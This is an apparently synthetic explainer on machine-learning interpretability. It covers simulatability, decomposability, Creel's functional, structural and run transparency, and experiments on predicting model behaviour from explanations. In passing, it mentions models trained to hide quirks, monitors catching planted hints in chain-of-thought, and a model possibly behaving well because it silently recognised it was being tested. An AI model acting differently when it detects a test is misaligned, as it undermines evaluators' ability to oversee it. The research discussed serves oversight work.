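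Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, number the levels the other way round. They call simulatability the first level, decomposability the second and algorithmic transparency the third, so a reader who takes "first" to mean lowest will get the scale upside down. They adopt the prediction reading and illustrate it with k-nearest neighbours, which has a clear procedure of finding the most similar past case and copying its class. But when they explain why neural networks fail, they refer to training and its "elusive loss function". Their version of the table also mixes strengths with weaknesses. Under algorithmic transparency, it lists for decision trees that people can follow the tree, but for linear regression that the variables are too complex to analyse without mathematical tools.

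*Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) presents three degrees "from the least to the most transparent", starting with algorithmic transparency. Four of its five authors also worked on the 2019 survey. Its definition of algorithmic transparency no longer mentions the error surface, and it explicitly defines a decomposable model as an algorithmically transparent one whose parts people can understand. This is the most consistent version of the nesting, though it is a matter of definition rather than a finding about models. The paper adds that the six transparent types are always algorithmically transparent, whatever their size.

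Later papers can also misstate the order. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) lists simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as "hierarchical levels" and states that each one encompasses the characteristics of the one before. Taken literally, this means that every algorithmically transparent model is also simulatable, which reverses the original claim. A decision tree with a million leaves is a counterexample because it is algorithmically transparent but too large for a person to simulate.

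Other authors, including Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, kept applying algorithmic transparency to the learning algorithm. Honegger (2018) does the same in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis that predates the nested levels, and says that someone can understand the learning algorithm without understanding the finished model or its individual predictions. Honegger also sets an unusually strict limit on simulatability, about two variables in a linear regression or four leaves in a decision tree, because people can hold so little in short-term memory. SCHUFA's twelve-criterion score would exceed this limit, although Anna can work it out with a pencil.

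| Source | Year | Order of the levels | "Algorithmic transparency" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | 2016 | None | Training |
| Honegger | 2018 | None | Training |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | 2019 | Nested, simulatability highest | Prediction, but justified by training |
| Belle and Papantonis | 2020 | Numbered, simulatability first | Prediction, but partly justified by training |
| Bennetot and colleagues | 2022 | Nested, simulatability highest | Prediction |
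| *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* | 2023 | Three levels, not nested | Training |
| *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* | 2025 | Nested, algorithmic transparency highest if taken literally | Prediction |
| Kieser and colleagues | 2025 | None | Training |
| *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* | 2026 | None | Prediction |
| Côté and Côté | 2026 | None | Training |

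*Interpretability is not Explainability* (2023) proposes a single definition meant to cover all three notions. Under this definition, a system is transparent if people have the definition of its algorithm and can reconstruct every operation that led to a given output. This seems too broad, because anyone with a neural network's weights and enough computing power could record every operation and still not know what any of the weights meant.

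### An eight-level alternative

Baqais, Baig and Grobler had already proposed a longer scale in OZCHI's *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), the proceedings of a workshop in Melbourne. Their scale starts at Level 1, the most transparent, and ranks methods by whether they use randomness, have a simple architecture and rest on an easy mathematical concept, and by how many iterations, or repeated steps, they run.

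| Level | Randomness | Architecture | Concept | Iterations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Simple | Simple | Few | Naive Bayes |
| 2 | No | Simple | Simple | Many | Decision trees |
| 3 | No | Simple | Hard | Few | Linear discriminant analysis |
| 4 | No | Simple | Hard | Many | Fuzzy logic |
| 5 | Yes | Simple | Simple | Few or many | Hill climbing |
| 6 | Yes | Simple | Hard | Few or many | Support vector machines, shallow neural networks |
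| 7 | Yes | Complex | Simple | Few or many | Random forests |
| 8 | Yes | Complex | Hard | Few or many | Deep learning |

The levels are ordered the way words are alphabetized, first by randomness, then by architecture, then by concept. Iterations only break ties among methods without randomness. Hill climbing, which repeatedly makes small changes and keeps those that help, therefore ranks below fuzzy logic even though its concept is simpler. The levels are ranked but not nested, since random forests at level 7 have a simpler concept than support vector machines at level 6.

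Four yes-or-no properties allow sixteen combinations, and the scale covers twelve. The other four describe methods with a complex architecture but no randomness, such as an expert system with thousands of handwritten rules.

Unlike the nested levels, this scale ignores the size of the finished model and the meaning of its inputs. A tree with seven questions and a tree with a million leaves are both at level 2. Randomness and iterations are often features of training, so a method can rank as less transparent for reasons that don't matter to someone checking a prediction. The paper is also inconsistent about support vector machines, because another of its diagrams labels their operations transparent on the grounds that they rest on explicit equations. The scale describes how hard a method is to learn about, so it would suit a student choosing what to study better than it suits Anna.

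### The three terms in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly treats the notions as separate requirements and picks those that fit the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* assigns each of its sixteen methods one main type of transparency, without ranking the types. It classes decision trees as simulatable, linear models as decomposable, and k-nearest neighbours as algorithmically transparent. To keep its standard trees simulatable, it allows at most six questions on a path. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) requires simulatability and decomposability, because biologists need to trace a prediction back to parts of a DNA sequence. It leaves out algorithmic transparency.

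Côté and Côté find that none of the three is enough on its own for setting insurance prices. They consider decomposability necessary but want to know exactly how much each input contributes. A large decision tree shows why the two differ: every question about age may be clear, but the effect of age is scattered over thousands of branches. They therefore define "functional transparency", which requires a model of the form

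g(prediction) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ),

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, each fⱼₖ is a surface for a pair of inputs, and g is a fixed conversion such as a logarithm. They stop at pairs because people cannot easily picture the joint effect of three or more inputs. An insurer can also compare the curves before and after retraining, and so measure how far the model has changed, where Lipton had hoped for a guarantee in advance. (The philosopher Kathleen Creel uses "functional transparency" for knowledge of a system's algorithm, which according to *Contextual Trust* (2023) Creel considers separable from two other forms.)

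Some authors have changed the terms further. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls a model decomposable if its output is a sum of contributions from its inputs, even if those contributions are hard to interpret. Lipton requires the parts to be interpretable. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses "simulatability" for how well someone can predict a model's outputs from explanations of it, which does not require following any of the model's calculations. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) treats algorithmic transparency as a goal when explaining deep networks that detect objects in images, although such networks have none on the nested scale. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a model is "simulatable" or "decomposable" unless the author defines the word.

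### When most systems share the bottom class

The leading chatbots and image generators are deep neural networks, so none of them reaches any level on the nested scale. If 99 of 100 leading systems reached no level and one was decomposable, the scale could rank only the 99 pairs that include the decomposable one, or 2% of the 4,950 possible pairs.

The scale also misses partial progress. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats the transparency of language models as the extent to which people can inspect and understand them. Its examples include "induction heads", components that account for much of how language models learn from examples in their prompts. Researchers have also described the algorithms inside some very small language models. But decomposability requires an explanation of every part, so a network with 90% of its parts explained would rank no higher than one with none. Reporting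 the percentage would help, though someone would first have to decide what counts as a part and whether all parts matter equally.

*LLM-FACETS* (2026) uses other criteria, including whether a language model communicates its uncertainty, whether users can trace its answers to sources, and whether outsiders can audit its evaluation. These criteria can distinguish two chatbots that reach none of the levels. But they are different kinds of transparency, so combining them into a ranking would again require weights.

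The nested scale is more useful where a transparent model is a realistic alternative. Côté and Côté cite two studies in which explainable boosting machines predicted insurance data about as well as XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient tree boosting. An insurer could therefore move out of the bottom class with little or no loss of accuracy, an option that a company running a chatbot does not have.

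## Whether people can predict what a model will do

Researchers can test Lipton's simulatability by giving a person the model and an input, asking for the output, and recording whether the answer is right and how long it took. In a related "what if" test, they show the person the output for one input and ask what the model would do if that input changed slightly. In the simulation test, Anna would work out her score of 840 points from SCHUFA's table. In the "what if" test, researchers would tell her the score and ask what it would be after twenty years at her address.

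A person may be able to work through a model's calculations without being able to predict its decisions, and vice versa. Someone may fill in every line of a worksheet correctly without noticing which inputs mattered. A broker who has watched a lender for years may predict its next decision without ever having seen its model.

### Trees, regressions and small networks

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* gave both tests to 1,000 people recruited online. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The researchers trained the models on artificial data with two to five inputs and no real-world meaning, so participants could not use knowledge of the subject. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for each multiplication and sum. In the "what if" test, they could see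 their earlier working on the worksheets but had no blanks for recalculating. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had genuinely tried.

| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
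| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People did better than chance on every test except the "what if" test for networks. They were better at simulating trees than at simulating logistic regressions or networks, but the gap between those two was too small to be reliable.

Guessing inflates these percentages. If a share k of people can work out the answer and the rest guess, the expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. On that assumption, about 54% of participants could simulate the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. The models had at most five inputs, and logistic regression is a standard example of an interpretable model.

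Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. The researchers suspect people kept going because they feared losing their $3.50 payment. Someone checking a loan decision might give up sooner. The "what if" test took much less time, which suggests that people reasoned about the change rather than repeating the whole calculation.

The researchers also tested whether counting the operations a computer performs to run a model could replace such experiments. In a tree, each question takes three operations and the leaf takes two, so a path of five questions takes 17. For trees, participants' accuracy fell clearly as the count rose, but the other two models showed no clear trend. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. Only networks were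 that large, so the difficulty may come from networks themselves rather than the number of operations.

### Some operations are harder than others

Counting the operations in a formula treats an addition and a cosine as equally difficult. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) used a survey to estimate how much each feature of a formula adds to its difficulty. The survey collected 334 responses, each with eight multiple-choice questions. Half the questions tested simulation, for example by asking for the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28 (the answer is about −41). The other half tested decomposability by asking how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is always defined.

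The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence, and then fitted a formula that predicts the result as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5n − 3.4a − 4.5c

Here s is the formula's size, counting its variables, constants and operations; n is the number of operations; a is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and roots; and c is the number of times one of these non-arithmetic operations acts directly on the result of another.

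The formulas x + y and sin(cos(x)) both have size 3, but the first scores 78.0 and the second 66.2. A sum of fifteen variables scores 66.3, although it takes fourteen operations and sin(cos(x)) takes only two. Nesting two unfamiliar functions is thus about as hard for readers as a long, simple sum.

The exact weights are not very reliable. Virgolin and colleagues fitted them to 73 data points, and the formula explains only about 55% of the variation in data that was not used to fit it. Longer formulas also tend to contain more operations, so the small weight on size depends on the other terms, much as the weight on vaccination depended on whether the flu model included age. The score also combines what people can do with how sure they feel. The respondents came mostly from research institutes and an online mathematics forum, so they probably found cosines easier than most borrowers would.

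### Whether seeing a model exposes its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are more likely to notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Each participant had a model with either two or eight inputs, and saw either its weights or only its predictions. The models made the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

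In the first two experiments, participants practised on ten apartments. For each new apartment, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even the participants who saw no weights and had only the practice examples to go on. So people can learn to predict a model from its behaviour without knowing how it works, and seeing the mechanism may not help them.

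The researchers then showed participants an apartment that the model badly overpriced. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. The researchers found the same effect in the second experiment, which repeated the first with prices cut to a tenth, closer to typical American ones.

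In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the effect disappeared. It returned in the fourth, which did not ask for early estimates or for guesses of the model's prediction. When a message in red pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the weights no longer made a detectable difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had drawn attention away from the apartment. This explanation fits the results, though the experiments did not measure attention directly.

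Seeing the two-input model's weights did not make people follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments either, although following them would have improved their estimates. But the researchers found the bathroom problem by reading the weights, so transparency helped analysts looking for a weakness even though it hindered people estimating prices. This difference matters when a lender decides whether to show a model to its loan officers or its auditors.

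### Ranking models by family or by size

The 2019 results seem to show that people simulate trees better than logistic regressions, and regressions better than networks. However, the experiment did not separate the type of model from its size or presentation. The networks always needed more operations than the regressions, and the trees were shown as diagrams while the others were shown as arithmetic. The ranking therefore holds only for the models tested, at those sizes and in those formats. It gives no reason to think that people would simulate a tree with a million leaves better than a network with three units.

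Ranking models by size has better support, but only within one family and one format. Longer paths made trees harder to follow, and people simulated the visible linear model better with two weights than with eight. Size is a poor guide across families, because the survey of formulas shows that the type of operation can matter more than the number of operations. These experiments do not support a general ranking by either family or size.

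The experiments also tested mostly laypeople on small models. An actuary would make fewer arithmetic mistakes than a lay participant paid $3.50, but might also expect a pricing model to behave sensibly and miss the cases where it doesn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ for domain experts, data scientists or other types of model.

### Predicting a language model from its explanations

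No one can work through a large language model by hand, but researchers can use a version of the "what if" test. The model answers a question and explains its answer. A predictor, which can be a person or another model, then guesses how the first model will answer a related question, once without the explanation and once with it. Researchers call the property they are testing counterfactual simulatability. The round without the explanation is essential because a predictor can often do well just by assuming that the model will repeat its first answer.

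Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 people. The participants predicted how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer altered versions of 50 yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people, but the evidence is weak. A gain of two points on about 700 predictions could easily be chance, and confidence rose far more than accuracy did. Some explanations also misled people who had been right. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

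In the same study, language models acting as predictors gained much more than people did. Average accuracy rose by about 15 points for a stronger predictor and 30 for a weaker one. But on the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Large gains for machine predictors are therefore poor evidence that people would gain as well.

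Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations of 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five models acted as predictors, and some of them were also among the 18. Most questions described a person and asked for a judgement, for example whether a patient had heart disease. The second question in a pair usually changed one or two facts. To compare models that were easy to predict with models that were not, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

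normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a normalized gain of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, or 4 to 11 extra correct predictions per hundred. Averaged over the models, the gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but proprietary models showed no clear trend, so these results do not support a general ranking by size either.

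In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. The explanation gave a clear and plausible rule, but anyone who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the car would continue straight.

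Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a normalized gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

Predictions of longer outputs are harder to score, because no one can predict a whole paragraph word for word. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the points in an explanation reappeared in the model's output for a similar input. Student annotators found 81% to 89% of the points in news summaries, but 51% to 59% in medical suggestions. The researchers did not measure how well readers could predict the outputs without the explanations. Readers can guess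 without an explanation that a news summary will mention the main event, so the explanations may contribute little to the high figure for news.

### How much predictors learn about the particular model

An explanation can improve predictions because it shows how a particular model decides, or because it contains information that would help predict any competent model. To separate these effects, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by only 2 to 4 points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% with the models' own explanations to 31.7% with the replacements. Across the five families, the replacements produced about nine-tenths of the original gain.

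Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining tenth of the measured benefit, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The other nine-tenths seem at least as important for someone who wants to understand a particular system, because they did not require an explanation from the system itself.

A reading-comprehension test gave similar results. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict how three other models would answer a second question about the same passage. A model's step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while a short justification written after the answer added only 3 to 4. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, and naming the most influential word added almost nothing. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for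 its own answers and by an average of 18 for the other two models' answers. One successful explanation included the fact that the passage never mentioned the "Office of Eastern Medicine", which led the predictor to expect no answer to a question about it. Because this is a fact about the passage, it would help predict the answer of any model that had read the passage carefully.

Training models to write explanations that help predict their behavior may make those explanations more useful, but so far the benefit depends heavily on the test. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) improved a monitor's accuracy by 35 points on questions with planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only 2 points on more general variations.

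### Predicting from inside the network

If a model's own account is unreliable, its internal workings might be a better guide. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unexpected behaviour that arose largely in real users' conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short program that picks random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The misleading names had apparently caused the error.

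In each case, Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the target model's behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that translate activations, the values a network computes as it processes text, into descriptions or lists of concepts. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead.

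The tools usually picked up both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The researchers checked one tool's outputs for explicit causal statements and found them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Earlier studies had found such tools useful for models that researchers had trained to hide a quirk. In those models, the quirk shows up as something foreign to the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the text. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that better tools, or access to the weights as well as the activations, might help more.

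They also found no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report. They trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because Mayne and colleagues compared written explanations from much larger models, while this study compared trained yes-or-no predictions. Still, any advantage a model has in explaining itself looks small.

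The value of an explanation also depends on who reads it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour, and the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong. A simulatability score therefore depends on the predictor as well as the explanation, and a developer who reports only the score for a weak predictor could make a model look more transparent than it is to an expert.

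Predicting the result of the edit has little practical value in itself, because anyone who can query the model can make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues regard their test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised that it was being tested. There is little reason to trust a tool on those questions if it fails on ones with known answers.

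## Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Someone who cannot predict a system's outputs may still know a lot about it, such as the rules it follows, how its programmers wrote it, or what happened the last time it ran. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, treats these as three forms of transparency:

- **Functional transparency:** knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns an input into an output.
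- **Structural transparency:** understanding how the code carries out that algorithm. Being able to read the code is not enough, because a person must also see how it brings about the result.
- **Run transparency:** knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

SCHUFA's points table shows Anna the algorithm behind her score. It does not show how the software finds the age of her oldest bank contract, or what it does if two banks report different dates. It also does not show whether the program used an up-to-date record on the day she applied.

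Creel's examples come mostly from science. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register 600 million particle collisions a second and keep about 100. Physicists have considered letting deep learning make the selection, which worries those who want to check what the system throws away. Scientists need transparency to explain their results and to find artifacts, results caused by a fault in the system rather than by the thing they are studying.

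Creel sets aside two of Burrell's three sources of opacity, secrecy and users' lack of skill. The scheme covers only what remains opaque to skilled people with full access. A company that publishes its code therefore ends the secrecy, but it does not necessarily provide any of the three forms of transparency.

The scheme builds on three levels at which people can understand an information-processing system, distinguished by the vision researcher David Marr. The top level is what the system computes and why, the middle level is the representation and algorithm it uses, and the bottom level is the hardware. Creel compares functional transparency to Marr's middle level and run transparency to the bottom one, though run transparency also covers the input data. Marr's top level has no counterpart in Creel's scheme. The man who asked SCHUFA what his flat had to do with his finances was asking about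 that level, and he could not have found the answer through any of the three forms of transparency.

### Where each form goes missing

A program can lack functional transparency even if people wrote every line of it. Climate models combine sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and programmers get the parts to work together with "kludges", local fixes that have no basis in theory. Suppose a cloud module sometimes produces negative humidity, and a programmer adds a line that replaces negative values with zero. Colleagues then tune the ocean module with this line in place. The output now depends on the line, so the model's scientific rules no longer fully describe what the program does.

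In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that complex climate models are extremely difficult or even impossible to understand analytically. They would call a model transparent if scientists could tell how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. Creel replies that this would not be enough. For example, Ray Fair's 1978 model of elections suggests that a strong economy gets the governing party re-elected. Political scientists can credit the model's correct predictions to that one factor and still not know why it works.

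Lenhard and Winsberg's pessimism may also go too far. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing Errors in Climate Model Intercomparisons*, points out that scientists do diagnose climate models' errors, perhaps through working knowledge they have never put into words. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of simulations to poor software engineering rather than the limits of the human mind. If that is right, better engineering could make climate models more transparent, but it would do little for a neural network, because no programmer wrote its weights.

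Code can contain unnoticed mistakes even when everyone knows the algorithm. CLASS and CAMB are two standard software packages in cosmology, one written in C and the other in Fortran. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with both. By comparing the results, they found previously unknown coding errors without first understanding the code. To bring the packages into full agreement, they also had to check details such as how accurately each one computed integrals. The comparison would have missed any mistake that both packages shared.

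A run can go wrong even when the algorithm and the code are both correct. Balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere to measure radiation left over from the early universe, and cosmic rays there can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1. If a byte holds the number 20, which is 00010100 in binary, flipping its first bit turns it into 148. Nobody could discover this error by reading the code. Research teams therefore use hardware that resists such flips and can detect and repair the ones that occur.

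Creel's other example of run opacity fits the definition less well. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and these scores often count prior arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the scores will be biased against that group. Creel notes that neither the algorithm nor the code would reveal this bias. But a complete record of one defendant's run would not reveal it either, because it would just show, say, three prior arrests, correctly entered and weighted. The bias arose when the police made the arrests, before the program ran. Creel asks for knowledge of how the data were collected, which stretches "run" well beyond a single execution.

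### Why one path is not the whole model

The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already proposed an influential definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowing how it reached its result. It is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes such knowledge impossible. This definition makes opacity a relation between a process and a person, whereas other writers treat it as a property of the system. Greif discusses this difference in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*.

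Humphreys suggested that even a very complex computation would become transparent in principle if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that speed doesn't prevent transparency, because people can examine even the fastest calculation afterwards from its code and logs. The number of steps is a problem, since checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime. Even a person who checked every step might not see how the steps work together to produce the result.

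Lipton's simulatability avoids the problem of length by requiring that a person can step through a prediction in reasonable time. Creel objects that this still tests only one path from one input to one output. Suppose a lender's decision tree has a million leaves, but its first step is to reject anyone under 18. A 17-year-old can trace that decision in five seconds without learning how the lender treats adults. Creel's own example is an input that immediately triggers an error message. If tracing one such path were enough, very complicated programs would count as transparent because of their simplest case.

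Creel acknowledges that Lipton may have meant every path. Lipton's other wording, that a person can contemplate the entire model at once, supports this reading, although Creel regards that as a different form of transparency.

If a person must be able to step through every possible path, the balanced tree of depth 20 would take more than three years at five seconds per question. Creel's objection is instead that there are infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can try them all. To be sure of having covered every path, a person needs a map of the program's parts and how they interact, and anyone with such a map already has structural transparency. Creel concludes that understanding how the parts relate is the more complete form of knowledge, and that the ability to follow all the paths depends on it.

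The point about infinite inputs does not apply to every model. Anna's income could be any number, but a tree with a million leaves sorts all possible incomes into a million paths. A program with loops may have no limit on its number of paths. The point about the map applies even to trees, because the tree's diagram shows that a list of its paths is complete.

Someone can also know every path without knowing the algorithm. For example, the million paths might together approximate the rule "approve the loan if debts are below 40% of income". A tree that tests debts and income separately needs many small steps to approximate this rule, so a person could check each path correctly and never notice the rule.

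### Are the three forms independent?

Creel claims that a person can have any one of the three forms of transparency without the other two. Humphreys expected that breaking a process into acceptable steps would also reveal its algorithm. We can test Creel's claim by trying to construct an example of each form without the other two.

Anna seems to have only functional transparency, since she knows the points table but has seen neither the software nor a record of its run. The program may not follow the algorithm that SCHUFA published. Cosmologists faced the same problem with CLASS and CAMB before they found the errors in those programs. But Anna can compare her own total with her official score. If they match, and other people's do too, she has good evidence that the program follows the published algorithm, so she has functional transparency without seeing the code.

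Structural transparency alone is harder to find. Suppose a programmer inherits a few lines of uncommented code that divide one number by another, keep the remainder, and repeat with the second number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. Starting from 48 and 18, the code gets remainders of 12, 6 and 0, and returns 6. The programmer understands every line but does not recognise Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. The programmer still knows the algorithm, the rule that turns the inputs into the output, and lacks only its purpose, which belongs to Marr's top level. In a program this small, understanding the code is enough to know the algorithm. *Contextual Trust* also calls it plausible that source code sometimes provides functional transparency.

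A neural network is a better candidate for structural transparency without knowledge of the algorithm. Creel notes that someone with the weights of a fairly small network could trace every neuron's response to an image and work out the final classification, but still not know why the network classified it that way or how much each neuron contributed. This person knows the network's parts and connections but not the algorithm it learned. That counts as structural transparency if the term means knowing the parts and how they connect, but not under Creel's stricter wording, which requires understanding how the code brings about the result.

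Someone can have run transparency alone for individual facts about a run. For example, an engineer can learn from the hardware that a flipped bit changed a stored reading from 20 to 148 during a balloon flight, without knowing anything about the software that analyses the readings. But the engineer would have to follow the code to know how this affected the final map of the sky.

The three forms are therefore more independent in one direction than in the other. Someone who knows an algorithm can't infer how the code is written, because programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, and can't learn what happened in a particular run from either the algorithm or the code. But a complete account of a run would draw on the code, and a complete understanding of the code would draw on the algorithm. Complete versions of the three forms might be nested, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take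 Lipton's notions to be. People usually have partial knowledge, though, and then the forms differ in kind rather than degree. The engineer with the flipped bit and Anna know different things about a system, and neither knows more than the other. Creel therefore recommends seeking the form that suits the task, though removing all opacity would require all three.

### What LIME supplies

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a post-hoc method for explaining a single output of any classifier. It creates many altered copies of the input and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple model to these results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) describes a flu diagnosis for which LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the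 absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

For example, suppose a hidden model computes x², and someone wants to know why it gives 9 for x = 3. Near 3, the best-fitting straight line is roughly 6x − 9, so the explanation is that the output rises by about 6 for each unit of x.

| x | Hidden model | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 |
| −3 | 9 | −27 |

The line is very accurate near 3 and badly wrong elsewhere, and the hidden model never computes it.

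According to Creel, LIME provides a type of functional transparency because it describes, in terms a doctor can use, the features that mattered for the decision. It provides no structural transparency because it does not show the components that produced the diagnosis. Creel says it provides no run transparency either. LIME explains a single decision, but it does so by running the classifier on altered cases and does not record what happened in the original run.

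The classification is hard to reconcile with Creel's argument against Lipton. If one path cannot represent a whole model, the model's behaviour around one input cannot either. Creel defines functional transparency as knowledge of how the whole works, and concedes that LIME does not provide the whole algorithm. "Local functional transparency" would be a more accurate name. A doctor could use LIME to notice a suspicious pattern, such as toe injuries counting towards a diagnosis of short-sightedness, but not to conclude that the classifier treats every patient the same way.

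Creel's other example is DeepDream, a Google tool that generates images to show which features a network detects. Its pictures of dumbbells included arms, perhaps because the training images never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. Creel counts this as run transparency because it reveals something about the training data, but the pictures also show which features the trained network uses, which sounds like functional transparency. The example is hard to classify partly because Creel applies functional transparency to both the learning algorithm and the learned one, though Creel encourages others to subdivide the forms. Separating training runs from prediction runs in a similar way would help with DeepDream.

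Durán proposes justifying trust in an output without looking inside the algorithm, by relying on indicators such as formal tests, expert competence and sound research practice. He calls this view computational reliabilism. One of his examples is a network that sorted ID photos into criminals and non-criminals and scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy. An account of its workings might trace a classification to the curve of someone's mouth, and so seem to justify it, although the project lacks scientific merit. The example shows that transparency is not sufficient for trust, but transparency can still be useful, because learning that the network relies on mouths is a good reason to doubt it.

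### Published weights and code

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of language models, classifies a model as transparent if its developers disclose its architecture and parameters. In Creel's terms, this disclosure mainly removes secrecy. It also lets an engineer study the code that runs the model. But models with the same architecture can share that code and differ only in their weights, and reading the weights does not reveal the learned algorithm.

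In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to recover the algorithm from the weights. They split the weights of a small language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original, so that only a small fraction of the pieces matters for any one input. To check that the other pieces are unnecessary, they removed them in the combinations most likely to damage the output. They understood one piece well enough to change the model's predictions of emoticons by editing it by hand. But they traced only a few behaviours through the model, and write that a full picture would require scaling up this kind of analysis considerably.

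### Tracing one answer through a language model

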